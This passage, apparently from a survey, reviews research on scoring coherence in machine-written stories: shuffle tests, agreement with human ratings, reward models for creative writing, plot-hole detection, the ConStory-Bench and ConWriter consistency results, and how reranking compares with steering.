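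Laban and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on shuffled articles from *The Wall Street Journal*. Training took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor, and the model then identified 97.8% of the originals in the test set, more than any earlier system. They suspected that it had mostly learned to spot signs of shuffling. An article that opens with "He also said", for example, is probably out of order, and a model can detect this without following what the article is about. They also cite research in which models that did better on the shuffle test were not necessarily better at ranking machine-written summaries.

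Their remedy was to ban shuffled text from training. An ordinary language model can still be tested by checking whether it gives the original text a higher probability than the shuffled copy. GPT-2 Medium did so for more than 90% of news articles and legal bills and for 89% of stories from Reddit. Common phrases give neither version an advantage, because both contain the same sentences. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding by Krishna and colleagues that GPT-2 XL usually gave machine-written continuations a higher probability than human ones.

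Laban and colleagues then made the test harder by keeping groups of consecutive sentences together and shuffling the groups. They cut every text to at most 20 sentences. With groups of five, a 20-sentence text has three joins between groups, so at least 16 of its 19 original transitions remain. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Sentences per group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
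| People, news | 97.5 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium, news | 95.3 | 91.4 | 89.5 | 87.4 | 85.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium, legal bills | 98.7 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 94.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium, Reddit stories | 89.5 | 76.9 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 53.8 |

People needed about 40% more time for the larger groups but stayed almost as accurate. GPT-2's accuracy on stories fell nearly to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had relied mainly on the links between neighbouring sentences. The people judged only news. Some Reddit stories may make sense in more than one order, which could explain part of GPT-2's drop. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and later models would probably do better. Still, a scorer that does well on the ordinary shuffle test may fail to detect when a story's paragraphs are in the wrong order.

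### Agreement with human ratings

Human ratings cover more kinds of fault than shuffling does. *OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) collected ratings of 2,000 machine-written stories from Mechanical Turk workers. Half of the stories had five sentences, and the rest had about 250 words. The workers took off points for repetitive plots, unrelated events, conflicting logic and chaotic scenes. Each batch also contained a human story and a deliberately damaged one. If a worker gave the human story less than 4 out of 5 or the damaged one more than 2, the researchers threw out that worker's ratings for the batch. They threw out 75.4% of the batches of longer stories.

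Of the scorers, UNION agreed best with the remaining ratings. It is a discriminator trained to distinguish human stories from negative examples with several kinds of error. Its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.41 for the short stories and 0.33 for the longer ones, so for the longer stories they account for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

Even these figures overstate how well these scorers would work for reranking. The stories came from five models of very different quality, so a scorer can do fairly well by recognising the worst models' stories, whereas a reranker has to choose among drafts by a single base model. When Guan and colleagues analysed the longer stories one model at a time, UNION's correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.15, with 0.04 for GPT-2.

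They also altered human-written stories, changing one thing at a time, and measured how closely UNION's score tracked whether a story was intact. A value of 0 means the change had no consistent effect on the score.

| Change to the story | Five-sentence stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a phrase or sentence | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Negating statements or reversing their meaning | 0.17 | 0.37 |
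| Reversing cause and effect | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Reversing the order of events in time | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Adding typos to fewer than 2% of the words | 0.60 | 0.38 |

A good coherence scorer would have high values in every row except the last. But typos changed UNION's score more consistently than reversing cause and effect did. Some of the reversals may have left a sensible story, but that could hardly explain so large a difference. UNION's performance also depended on which stories it was trained on. When it was trained on the longer stories, its scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with the ratings of the short ones, about half that of the version trained on short stories.

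*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) presents HANNA, a dataset of 1,056 stories. For each of 96 prompts, it has one story by a human writer and ten by different systems. Three workers gave every story a separate rating for each of six qualities, including coherence, defined as how much the story made sense. The researchers then compared the ratings of the machine-written stories with the scores from 72 automatic measures.

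When Chhun and colleagues averaged each system's scores over its 96 stories, the best measure for coherence had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. For individual stories written from the same prompt, the highest correlation was 0.38. Averaging cancels out many scoring errors, so a measure can rank systems well and still be poor at choosing one story from several, which is what reranking requires.

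The measure that reached 0.38 only counts repeated three-word sequences. In *Learning to Write*, too, the repetition discriminator raised human ratings more than the other discriminators did. The next two measures, both at 0.37, compare a story with a human story for the same prompt, but a system writing something new has no such human story.

The scorers' weak results were partly due to noise in the human ratings. Workers disagreed so much about coherence that the reliability of their average rating was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. In standard measurement theory, even a scorer that measured each story's true coherence perfectly could reach a correlation of only about √0.29, or 0.54, with such ratings. The workers' ratings for coherence and engagement were also more closely correlated than their ratings for any other two of the six qualities. A model trained on HANNA's coherence ratings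 would therefore partly learn which stories people enjoy.

### Three scorers in one story system

Deering and Penn (2025), in *An Analysis of Scoring Methods for Reranking*, trained such a model and used it to choose passages for new stories. They worked with the second version of DOC, which asked a language model yes-or-no questions instead of using trained classifiers, a change nobody had fully evaluated.

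GPT-4o wrote 16 outlines for them, each with no more than eight points, from prompts on the WritingPrompts forum. One is about a cheesemaker who sets out to slay a dragon. For each point, Llama-2-7B-chat wrote several versions of a passage. A beam search of width 3 then carried forward the sequences of passages with the best scores, and the highest-scoring sequence became the story. The researchers produced every story three times, with a different scorer each time:

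- **The probability of "yes".** The system shows Llama-2-7B-chat the passage and the planned event and asks whether the event happened. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes". Other questions deal with coherence and with whether the text is a story or just commentary about one.
- **A prompted rating.** The same model rates the passage from 1 to 5 on each of several qualities, with a description of what each number means.
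- **A fine-tuned scorer.** A copy of Llama-2-7B, trained on HANNA, predicts the ratings that people would give.

The first two scorers are simple language-model judges, and in both of them the model that wrote the drafts also judged them.

Deering and Penn checked the fine-tuned scorer on HANNA stories that they had kept out of its training. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which counts how often two sets of scores put a pair of stories in the same order:

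τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For coherence, τ was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the scorer agreed with people about which of two stories was more coherent 65% of the time. In an earlier study, a larger model, Beluga-13B, reached 0.26 with only a prompt. The 0.30 is for a scorer trained for three passes through the data, although the paper also describes the coherence correlations as extremely low before the sixth pass. For the story experiment, the researchers used a version trained for six passes to judge coherence and relevance.

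Sixty-four recruited readers then each read the three stories for one outline, rated them, and ranked them by how likely they would be to buy each one. Four readers judged each set. The stories averaged 3.37 out of 5 for coherence, on a scale where 3 meant a story that made sense overall but had some inconsistencies, and 4 meant one or two inconsistencies.

The coherence ratings for the three scorers did not differ significantly (p = 0.58). If the scorers were equally good, chance alone would produce differences at least this large in 58% of such experiments. Relevance and the reader's understanding of the characters' emotions showed no significant difference either.

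The rankings were less even. Deering and Penn converted them to a scale where higher numbers mean stronger preference. The readers also highlighted the part of each story that they thought matched each outline point, and the last column gives the share of the correct passage they highlighted.

| Scorer | Preference scale | Correct passage highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted rating | 0.884 | 47% |
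| Probability of "yes" | 0.464 | 53% |
| Fine-tuned on human ratings | −0.135 | 58% |

On a scale of this kind, the difference between two values normally gives the chance that a reader prefers one story to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( s_A − s_B )

The prompted rating is 1.019 above the fine-tuned scorer on this scale, which gives a 73% chance that a reader prefers its story. Deering and Penn give no margin of error for the scale, so the exact order is uncertain. But the scorer they trained on human ratings clearly did not produce the stories readers liked best, although its stories were the easiest to match to their outlines. Many readers said they chose a story partly for its coherence, and hardly any mentioned relevance.

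One likely reason for the disappointing result is that the fine-tuned scorer was trained on whole stories but used to judge single passages, a weakness that Deering and Penn acknowledge. Its training stories also came from GPT-2 and other models of that period, whose worst stories are repetitive or nonsensical. Llama-2-7B-chat has different faults, and the training data had no examples of them. The experiment also did not compare scoring methods alone, because the scorer based on "yes" rated only coherence, relevance and commentary, while the other two also rated empathy, engagement and complexity.

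It was also small, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in coherence. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point, the margin of error for the difference between two scorers would be about 0.35 points, even if all 64 ratings were independent.

The most important omission is that no readers saw stories written without reranking, so the published ratings don't show whether any of the three scorers improved coherence. If such stories would also have scored 3.37 for coherence, none of the scorers helped, but if they would have scored 2.9, all three helped about equally. The ratings also don't show whether the fine-tuned scorer chose worse passages than a random pick would have, or just less appealing ones than the other two scorers chose.

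Deering and Penn left this condition out because reranking had proved essential in Re3. But Re3 used a different base model and different scorers, so its result is weak evidence about the scorers tested here. Deering and Penn acknowledge that newer models might give a different result. A version that wrote the same number of drafts and chose among them at random would have shown whether the scorers helped.

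### Reward models for creative writing

HANNA is a small dataset to train on, and several groups have since built larger ones. They usually train reward models on pairs of texts with one marked as preferred, but the definition of "preferred" varies between tests. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses upvotes on pairs of human stories from Reddit. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five existing collections, four of them judged by experts. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses expert ratings of machine-written texts in eight genres, in English and Chinese. Xia and colleagues instead tested whether a scorer could pick the best of four stories.

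| Test | Size | Guessing | Best language-model judge | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | 2,480 pairs | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 4,729 pairs | 50% | 64.3% | 74.3% |
| *Beyond Correctness*, English | 1,200 pairs | 50% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| Xia and colleagues, all stories | 1,133 sets of four | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Xia and colleagues, coherence | 265 sets of four | 25% | 63.4% | 77.5% |

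In each test, the best reward model outperformed the best judge that worked only from a prompt. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Most of these figures concern general preference, which can have little to do with coherence. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs closely and found that the winning stories often had a surprising twist or a clever joke. Some of the losing stories were confusing, but incoherence was not typical. The main reward models of Chakrabarty and colleagues were trained on paragraphs that professional writers had edited to remove clichés, overwritten prose and similar faults. To measure taste alone, *Beyond Correctness* removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

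Under those conditions, four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7%, hardly better than guessing, and the language-model judges averaged 53.9%. *Beyond Correctness* interprets this as evidence that such models mainly learn to detect errors. Detecting errors might be an advantage when scoring coherence, but the test did not include the errors needed to find out. The 81.8% in the table comes from a single reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing. Written reasoning does not reliably help, since two other models of the same type scored between 50% and 63%, and adding it lowered the accuracy of trained models from 78% to 72% in the LitBench tests.

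Xia and colleagues come closest to isolating coherence. Four language models rated every machine-written story on five qualities. People checked the resulting rankings, and made their own where the models disagreed strongly. The researchers then grouped the sets of stories by the quality on which the winner had its largest lead, so winners in the coherence group were well ahead on coherence ratings. A scorer could still pick those winners without being able to identify a particular contradiction, or could pick them because they were also better in other ways.

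Even the preference scores partly reflect story length. In the Reddit data, the more popular story was the longer one in about 65% of pairs. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. They also trained a model on a million pairs without this correction, far more than the 43,827 pairs in the main training set. That model strongly favoured longer stories, and its accuracy levelled off at 70%.

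A scorer can also do well by recognising human writing rather than judging quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on their test and counted whichever text looked more human as its choice. The detector was not trained to judge quality, but it scored 65.0%, slightly above the best language-model judge. It scored 100% on one of the five collections, which pairs human texts with machine-written ones, and the best reward model scored 99.8% there. Averaged over the other four collections, the reward model scored 67.9% and the detector 56.2%. A reranker choosing among drafts by one model has no human text to recognise, so these lower figures are a better guide to what it can do.

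Other scorers have the opposite bias. GPT-4o scored only 40.9% on the same test, mainly because it usually preferred machine-written text to human text. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models also did much worse when the best story was by a person. For about 30,000 of their roughly 100,000 training pairs, they had a language model rewrite a human story under tight restrictions, such as changing only the ending so that the plot no longer made sense. The two versions were otherwise similar, which made it harder for the reward model to rely on length or subject.

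### Using reward models to select text

Three of these groups also used their reward models to choose among drafts. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people compared the reward model's highest-scored story with its lowest-scored one. They chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41% of the time. That difference is small for the best and worst of 64 stories as ranked by the model, and the top story's advantage over an ordinary draft is probably smaller.

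Chakrabarty and colleagues included the kind of control that Deering and Penn lacked. They started with 100 drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing text by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Fine-tuned versions of the same models then wrote 20 edited versions of each draft. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, the highest-scoring edit and, as a control, a randomly chosen edit by overall quality. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.58 for the highest-scoring edit, 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original.

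Selection therefore contributed much more of the improvement than editing alone. The experiment may understate the benefit of selection, because the researchers discarded edits that scored below the original before drawing the random one. An individual writer agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time when its two scores differed by half a point or less on a 10-point scale, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points. These results are good evidence that a scorer can select better prose, but the texts were too short to test whether it could select a better plot.

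Xia and colleagues used reward models to select whole stories. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked all 16. The researchers then compared reward models in pairs, checking which had picked the story that people ranked higher. Their own models picked the lower-ranked story in fewer than 30% of comparisons with other reward models, but these comparisons do not show how much the selected stories improved on a random one. People did not judge coherence separately in any of the three experiments.

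### Detecting plot holes

A plot-hole detector has a narrower task than a reward model because it only has to find statements that contradict the rest of the story. Ahuja and colleagues tested language models on 414 short stories, averaging 731 words. Half of the stories had a planted contradiction that people had confirmed. A second set contained 200 fairy tales, averaging 2,703 words.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on the short stories, at 76%. Nine English students had the same accuracy on a sample of 50 stories. The students mostly overlooked details, while the models often flagged things that were not errors. They treated a character's bluff as a contradiction, miscounted the surviving characters, or flagged magic in a fairy tale. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction when a character who had said he "will not try any suit more than once" tried on several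 suits.

Because a model can correctly guess that a story contains an error, Ahuja and colleagues used a stricter measure, which gave credit for a flawed story only if the model also identified a sentence containing the error and a sentence it contradicted. Always answering "no error" would score about 0.50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second check of each reported error, got the best score on the short stories, 0.68, which again equaled the students' score. On the longer stories, the best score was 0.53, barely above the 0.51 for always answering "no error".

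More reasoning did not help much. OpenAI's o1 was 71% accurate at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settled on a false suspicion and kept building on it. These models all date from early 2025 or before. The judge that Wan and Chen used in 2026 did not get worse as the text grew longer.

Ahuja and colleagues also ran their best detector on model-generated text. When models retold classic tales in a modern setting, it flagged errors in 27% to 53% of the retellings, depending on the model, compared with 14% of the originals. Summaries had errors too. In one original, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while asleep.

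The researchers used the detector only to count errors, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how well it might work for choosing among drafts. The detector wrongly flagged about 14% of the unaltered short stories, assuming the originals were free of errors. Since its accuracy on the balanced test was 74%, it must have caught about 62% of the planted errors. Suppose a base model writes 100 drafts and half contain an error of this kind. The detector would pass 43 of the 50 sound drafts and 19 of the 50 flawed ones. About 31% of the drafts that passed would contain such an error, compared with 50% without the detector. On the longer stories the detector's accuracy was only 60%, so it would remove fewer errors there.

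## Consistency errors in long stories by recent models

How much a discriminator could improve factual consistency depends on how often current models contradict themselves. Published counts range from one error in about eleven stories to nearly nine per story. The models differ, but much of the gap comes from how the researchers counted errors.

Several 2026 systems were tested on ConStory-Bench, which Li and colleagues built for *Lost in Stories* in March 2026. It has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, divided into four tasks. Generation prompts give only a brief setup, such as a dog whose illness forces it onto a strict diet. Continuation prompts supply an opening, expansion prompts an outline, and completion prompts a beginning and an ending.

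### Errors per ten thousand words

The benchmark divides errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | 6 | A promised confrontation never happens |
| Characterization | 4 | A character forgets someone they know well |
| World-building | 3 | A spell exceeds the stated limits of magic |
| Facts and details | 3 | A man's blue eyes turn emerald |
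| Narrative and style | 3 | The narration switches to "I" within a paragraph |

This is broader than factual consistency. An abandoned confrontation is a failure of plot coherence, and a change of style need not contradict anything.

The checker is o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. It searches each story for one category at a time, pairs passages that may conflict, decides whether they really do, and quotes both as evidence. The main measure is the number of errors E in a story, adjusted for its length of W words and averaged over all stories:

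errors per 10,000 words = 10,000 × E / W

An 8,000-word story with two errors therefore scores 2.5.

| Model or system | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 1.300 | 3,227 |
| SuperWriter | 0.674 | 6,036 |
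| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 |

GPT-5 had the lowest error density, and the median across the 31 models was 0.96. Many models stopped far short of the requested length, so they had less text to keep consistent. The last two rows are writing systems built on top of a model. SuperWriter reviews and revises its own text, while DOME updates its outline as it writes and stores facts in a graph. Both had much higher error densities than GPT-5 alone.

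Li and colleagues tested the checker on 200 stories in which a Qwen3 model had planted 1,000 contradictions. It found only 550, and 88% of the errors it reported were planted. Two professional web novelists found far fewer, 14% on average according to the paper's table and 17% according to its text. But they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so they are unlikely to have read closely. The test also didn't measure whether the checker and the novelists agreed about errors that models make by accident.

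### Where errors arise

Li and colleagues also recorded where each fact first appeared and where the story contradicted it. For six of the seven error types they analysed, the fact appeared on average 20% to 24% of the way through the story and the contradiction 34% to 49% of the way through. Geographical contradictions had the longest average gap, 31% of the story, or about 2,800 words in a story of 9,000. The average gap for confusions of narrative perspective was under 5%. A discriminator that reads only the preceding page could catch many of the perspective errors but would miss most of the geographical ones.

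Errors were more common where the base model was uncertain. In two Qwen3 models, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread, was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. A system could use entropy to decide when to check a passage, with little extra computation. But names, dates and numbers may be hard to predict even when they are correct, and the comparison did not control for this.

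### One benchmark, very different counts

Wan and Chen used 100 of the same prompts with newer models and a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In stories of about 10,000 words, each written all at once, they found 9.3 errors per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of the difference from the earlier results comes from how errors are counted. They report that the released ConStory-Bench code counts how many of the 19 error subtypes occur in a story, so five wrong birth dates count as one error. Counted that way, their figures fall to 6.2 and 5.4.

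That is still far above the rate measured with the original checker. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used o4-mini to judge stories of about 12,000 words by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found 0.66 errors per 10,000 words. They used fewer prompts, but most of this ninefold difference must come from the judge and its instructions. In one of Wan and Chen's trials, the judge's instructions referred to a marker that was missing from the story. Adding the marker nearly tripled the number of reported errors, and the share that proved genuine stayed about the same.

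*MUSE* (2026), another story system, used a different evaluation again, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge on 38 of the prompts. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the papers use the same benchmark and formula.

Human readers have checked a few stories. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes a system that keeps separate records of what is true in a story and what each character believes. With GPT-5 writing and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging, it scored 0.185, compared with 0.200 when GPT-5 was given the whole story so far. Two people with backgrounds in narrative analysis both read 36 stories from these two systems and a third. The final human count was five error types across all 36 stories, which is hard to explain because the two readers had independently agreed on seven. The judge flagged eight, of which four were correct, and missed one.

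Recent models plausibly make anywhere from well under one to several consistency errors per 10,000 words, but the judges agree about which errors are most common. Factual details and timelines were the main problems in the original test. Together with abandoned plots, they made up about two thirds of the errors Wan and Chen found when models wrote a story in one go.

### How ConWriter checks a scene

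ConWriter, released in August 2026, is designed to catch contradictions during writing. It requires no training and writes one scene at a time. It keeps a fixed record of the premise, the rules of the world, the characters' lasting attributes, the style and the task instructions. It also keeps a changing record of past events, the current state of people and objects, their relationships, the timeline and matters that later scenes must resolve. Together, the two records cover much more than the character attributes that Re3 recorded.

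For each planned scene, the system works as follows:

1. It retrieves the records that matter for the scene.
2. It lists what must be true beforehand, what the scene must change and what must not happen. It also checks that the records support the first list.
3. The base model drafts the scene from the plan, the records and the lists, with reminders about mistakes that this particular model tends to make.
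4. The system checks the draft against the lists, and separately for errors in timeline, characterization, facts, common sense and style.
5. If the draft passes, the system adds it to the story and updates the changing record.

The check adds up the violations of each kind, and a draft passes only if the total is zero:

V = V_before + V_after + V_forbidden + V_other

In the ferrywoman's story, the first list might state that Ilse cannot swim and that a rope is tied around her waist. The scene must end with the oar back in the boat, and Ilse must not swim. A draft in which she "dived after it, swam back with it in her teeth" returns the oar to the boat but breaks the rule against swimming.

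When a check fails, the base model rewrites only the sentences that caused the failure, perhaps so that Ilse hooks the oar with the rope. The system then checks the scene again, repeating the process up to a fixed limit. If the scene still fails, the system discards it and leaves the record unchanged. The published procedure then moves on to the next planned scene, which could leave a gap in the plot.

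ConWriter also estimates how uncertain the base model was about each sentence and checks risky scenes more closely. When the provider does not supply token probabilities, ConWriter estimates uncertainty from vocabulary and punctuation, which is a much cruder method. High uncertainty alone never triggers a rewrite.

### Results on 20 stories

Li, Yang and colleagues took the first five prompts from each of the four tasks and set three minimum lengths. The table shows errors per 10,000 words, as judged by o4-mini.

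| Base model | Minimum words | Direct generation | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3,000 | 0.166 | 0.855 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 6,000 | 0.411 | 0.471 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 12,000 | 0.330 | 0.327 | 0.163 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3,000 | 1.066 | 0.697 | 0.134 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6,000 | 0.642 | 0.357 | 0.297 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12,000 | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.326 |
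| GPT-5.4-nano | 3,000 | 0 | 0.129 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6,000 | 0.253 | 0.152 | 0.055 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 12,000 | 0.079 | 0.042 | 0.032 |

ConWriter had the lowest density in every row except one, where it tied with direct generation at zero. Some of these differences come from very few errors. In the first row, ConWriter's density was 79% lower than direct generation's, but the averages imply that each method made exactly one error in 20 stories. ConWriter's density was lower because its error was in a story nearly five times as long.

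The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are better evidence because it made more errors. At 12,000 words, ConWriter's stories were about as long as the directly generated ones, and the averages work out to 8 errors for ConWriter and 16 for direct generation. This is promising, though chance could account for some of the difference.

Storing facts evidently does not ensure that a model uses them correctly. DOME, which stores facts, did worse than direct generation in four of the nine rows. Wan and Chen also found more errors with DOME than with direct generation, 16.8 per 10,000 words compared with 9.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although they ran DOME on fewer prompts.

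With repeated correction, the error density of GPT-5, the strongest base model in the ConWriter experiment, fell from 0.314 to 0.068 at 3,000 words. At 6,000 and 12,000 words, the process did not reliably finish, because GPT-5 sometimes failed to fix the errors that the checks had found, or fixed them but missed the required length.

In an ablation with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3,000 words, removing the changing record raised the error density from 0.13 to 0.75. Removing the structured checks raised it to 0.68, and removing the uncertainty estimate raised it to 0.55. The reduced versions also produced stories about twice as long, with more facts that could conflict, so the removed parts may matter less than these figures suggest.

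With its checking, ConWriter used between 3 and 13 times as many tokens as direct generation on the five continuation prompts, depending on the base model. Direct generation could produce several complete drafts with that many tokens, but the experiment did not compare ConWriter with a system that wrote several drafts and kept the best.

### State checks and trained classifiers

A trained coherence classifier like Re3's scores how well a passage fits its surroundings, whereas a state check tests one statement. The state check can compare a new scene with a fact from 5,000 words earlier without rereading the text between them, and it identifies the sentence to rewrite. But it depends on the records and lists. If no condition required the doctor to visit the child, the check would miss the error when she spent the morning choosing curtains instead.

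ConWriter has no trained discriminator and does not choose among drafts or change token probabilities, so its results are not evidence that a coherence classifier reduces contradictions. A system could rerank several drafts of a scene by number of violations, but Li, Yang and colleagues did not try this.

The advantage of explicit records seems to grow with story length. Wan and Chen compared their records with a summary that the model rewrote after every chapter. They counted errors only in about the last 10,000 words of each story, checking that passage against everything before it, because a judge given a very long story reports too few errors for its length. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two methods did not differ significantly at 10,000 words. At 100,000 words, stories written with the records had 7.2 errors per 10,000 words, and those written with the summary had 9.4. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash,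 the figures were 7.2 and 11.8.

One example shows how a summary can introduce an error. In an early chapter, a character named Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. The summary later gives her birth year as "approximately 1963", and near the end the book gives her birth date as 6 February 1963. In the version with explicit records, her entry kept the year she first stated through every update.

### When similar models write, check and grade

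An explicit record can also preserve a mistake. In a horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, a Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the opening chapter. Four chapters later the model calls him Bishop Haldane, enters the new name in its record, and never uses the old one again. Wan and Chen point out that their system leaves it to the model to compare new entries with the earlier text, and GPT-5.6 Luna rarely did. ConWriter checks each scene before updating its record, but it uses no separately trained verifier. If the base model also does the checking, it may overlook the same errors it missed while writing.

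The judges that grade finished stories also make errors. When Wan and Chen tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on planted contradictions, they also inserted 24 passages that contained none. The judge reported a contradiction of the type being tested in 6 of them, and it filed each real contradiction under about four subtypes on average. A system could therefore lower its error score by writing in a way this judge flags less often, without becoming more consistent.

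DeepSeek-V4-Pro may also favour stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model of the same family. This could distort comparisons between base models, but it matters less when comparing stories by the same base model with and without explicit records. The improvement with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is from a different company, also suggests that favouritism is not the whole explanation. Similarly, ConWriter's gains with Qwen and DeepSeek models cannot come from o4-mini favouring OpenAI's writing.

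A more serious concern is that ConWriter checks for the same five categories of error as the benchmark's checker. This design is sensible, but it means the test measures how well the system removes the errors it was built to look for. Problems outside those categories could remain or get worse, and Li, Yang and colleagues did not have people read the stories.

The overlap is greater when a model is trained on a judge's scores. Wan and Chen trained Qwen3.5-4B with rewards from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade the results. Errors fell from 15.6 to 12.1 per 10,000 words on 20 prompts, but the model may have partly learned which errors DeepSeek models tend to overlook.

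Some evidence supports the judges. For *From Personas to Plot* (2026), researchers reviewed criticisms that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini had made of long stories, without knowing which model had made each criticism or which system had written the story. They generally found the criticisms justified. However, they started from the models' own explanations, which makes agreement easier, and they reviewed only reported problems, so the review could not reveal any that the judges missed.

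## Reranking and steering compared

Reranking and steering can use the same base model and discriminator, and in theory they can produce the same stories with the same frequency. They differ in practice because neither can carry out the full calculation, and each approximates it differently.

### One distribution, two ways to sample it

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, turned the scoring rule from *Learning to Write* into a probability distribution:

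P_new(y | x) = P(y | x) × exp( s(x, y) ) / Z(x)

As before, x is the prefix, y is the continuation and s is the discriminator's score. Z(x) sums the numerator over every possible continuation so that the new probabilities add up to one. The term "energy" comes from physics, where less likely states have higher energy. Here the energy is −s, and "residual" means that the discriminator only has to learn the base model's errors. Apart from Z, the logarithm of this formula is the scoring rule with a control strength of 1. Holtzman and colleagues searched for continuations with high totals, whereas sampling from this distribution sometimes returns one with a lower total.

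Nobody can compute Z, because even a 40-token continuation has about 50,000⁴⁰ possibilities. Deng and colleagues avoided it by resampling:

1. The base model writes n continuations.
2. The discriminator scores each one.
3. The system picks one at random, choosing continuation i with probability exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The last step leaves out the base model's probability because the model already generates likely continuations more often, so including the probability would count it twice. This is also a reason to leave it out of RankGen's ranking, although RankGen keeps the top-scoring continuation instead of drawing one at random.

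The researchers trained the discriminator to tell human continuations from the base model's. If it gives a continuation a probability p of being human, exp(s) is the odds that it is human, p / (1 − p). Three drafts with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have odds of 9, 1 and 0.11, so sampling in proportion to these odds picks them 89%, 10% and 1% of the time. Best-of-N would always pick the first. With a perfect discriminator, weighting the base model's distribution by the odds would make it match the distribution of human text exactly, provided the base model could write everything that people write.

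In the experiments, the system drew 10,000 drafts for each 40-token continuation of a news article. When the discriminator was bidirectional, judges preferred the draft it chose to ordinary output for 56% to 59% of 333 passages. With a left-to-right discriminator, they did so for 53%, which was not significantly better than chance. This weakens the case for steering, which usually relies on left-to-right discriminators to save computation. The companion paper, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020), also uses discriminators that read the entire sequence at once. A steering discriminator can't do this because the rest of the text hasn't been generated yet.

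The same distribution can also be written one token at a time:

P_new(token | prefix) = P(token | prefix) × A(prefix + token) / A(prefix)

A is the average of exp(s) over all the ways the base model might finish the text. The token-by-token formula is therefore the steering formula with this average in place of FUDGE's predicted chance of success, and exact steering would give the same results as resampling from an unlimited number of drafts. Deng and colleagues used the token-by-token version only for a small qualitative analysis, because estimating A requires generating many continuations for every candidate token. FUDGE's discriminator predicts the average instead, so steering is inaccurate when that prediction is wrong, while reranking is inaccurate when there are too few drafts.

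*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a limit on the second kind of error. If Pₙ is the distribution that results from resampling n drafts, then

KL( P_new ‖ Pₙ ) ≤ log( 1 + CV² / n )

CV is the standard deviation of exp(s) across the base model's drafts, divided by its mean. Suppose good drafts have a weight of 1, bad ones have a weight of almost 0, and a share p of drafts are good. Then CV² is about (1 − p) / p. If 30% of drafts are good, ten drafts lower the limit to 0.21. If one in a million is good, the limit with ten drafts is 11.5, and all ten will almost certainly be bad.

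Deng and colleagues warn that a weak base model makes this worse. The number of drafts needed becomes impractical, and the discriminator can succeed in training by recognising crude faults, so it mostly just avoids the worst drafts.

### A story in twelve passages

A calculation shows why it matters how often a system selects. Suppose a story has 12 passages, each with a 0.3 chance of being coherent, and succeeds only if all 12 are coherent.

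| Procedure | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One whole draft | 0.3¹² | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Ten whole drafts and a perfect judge | 1 − (1 − 0.3¹²)¹⁰ | 1 in 190,000 |
| Ten candidates per passage and a perfect judge | (1 − 0.7¹⁰)¹² | 71% |
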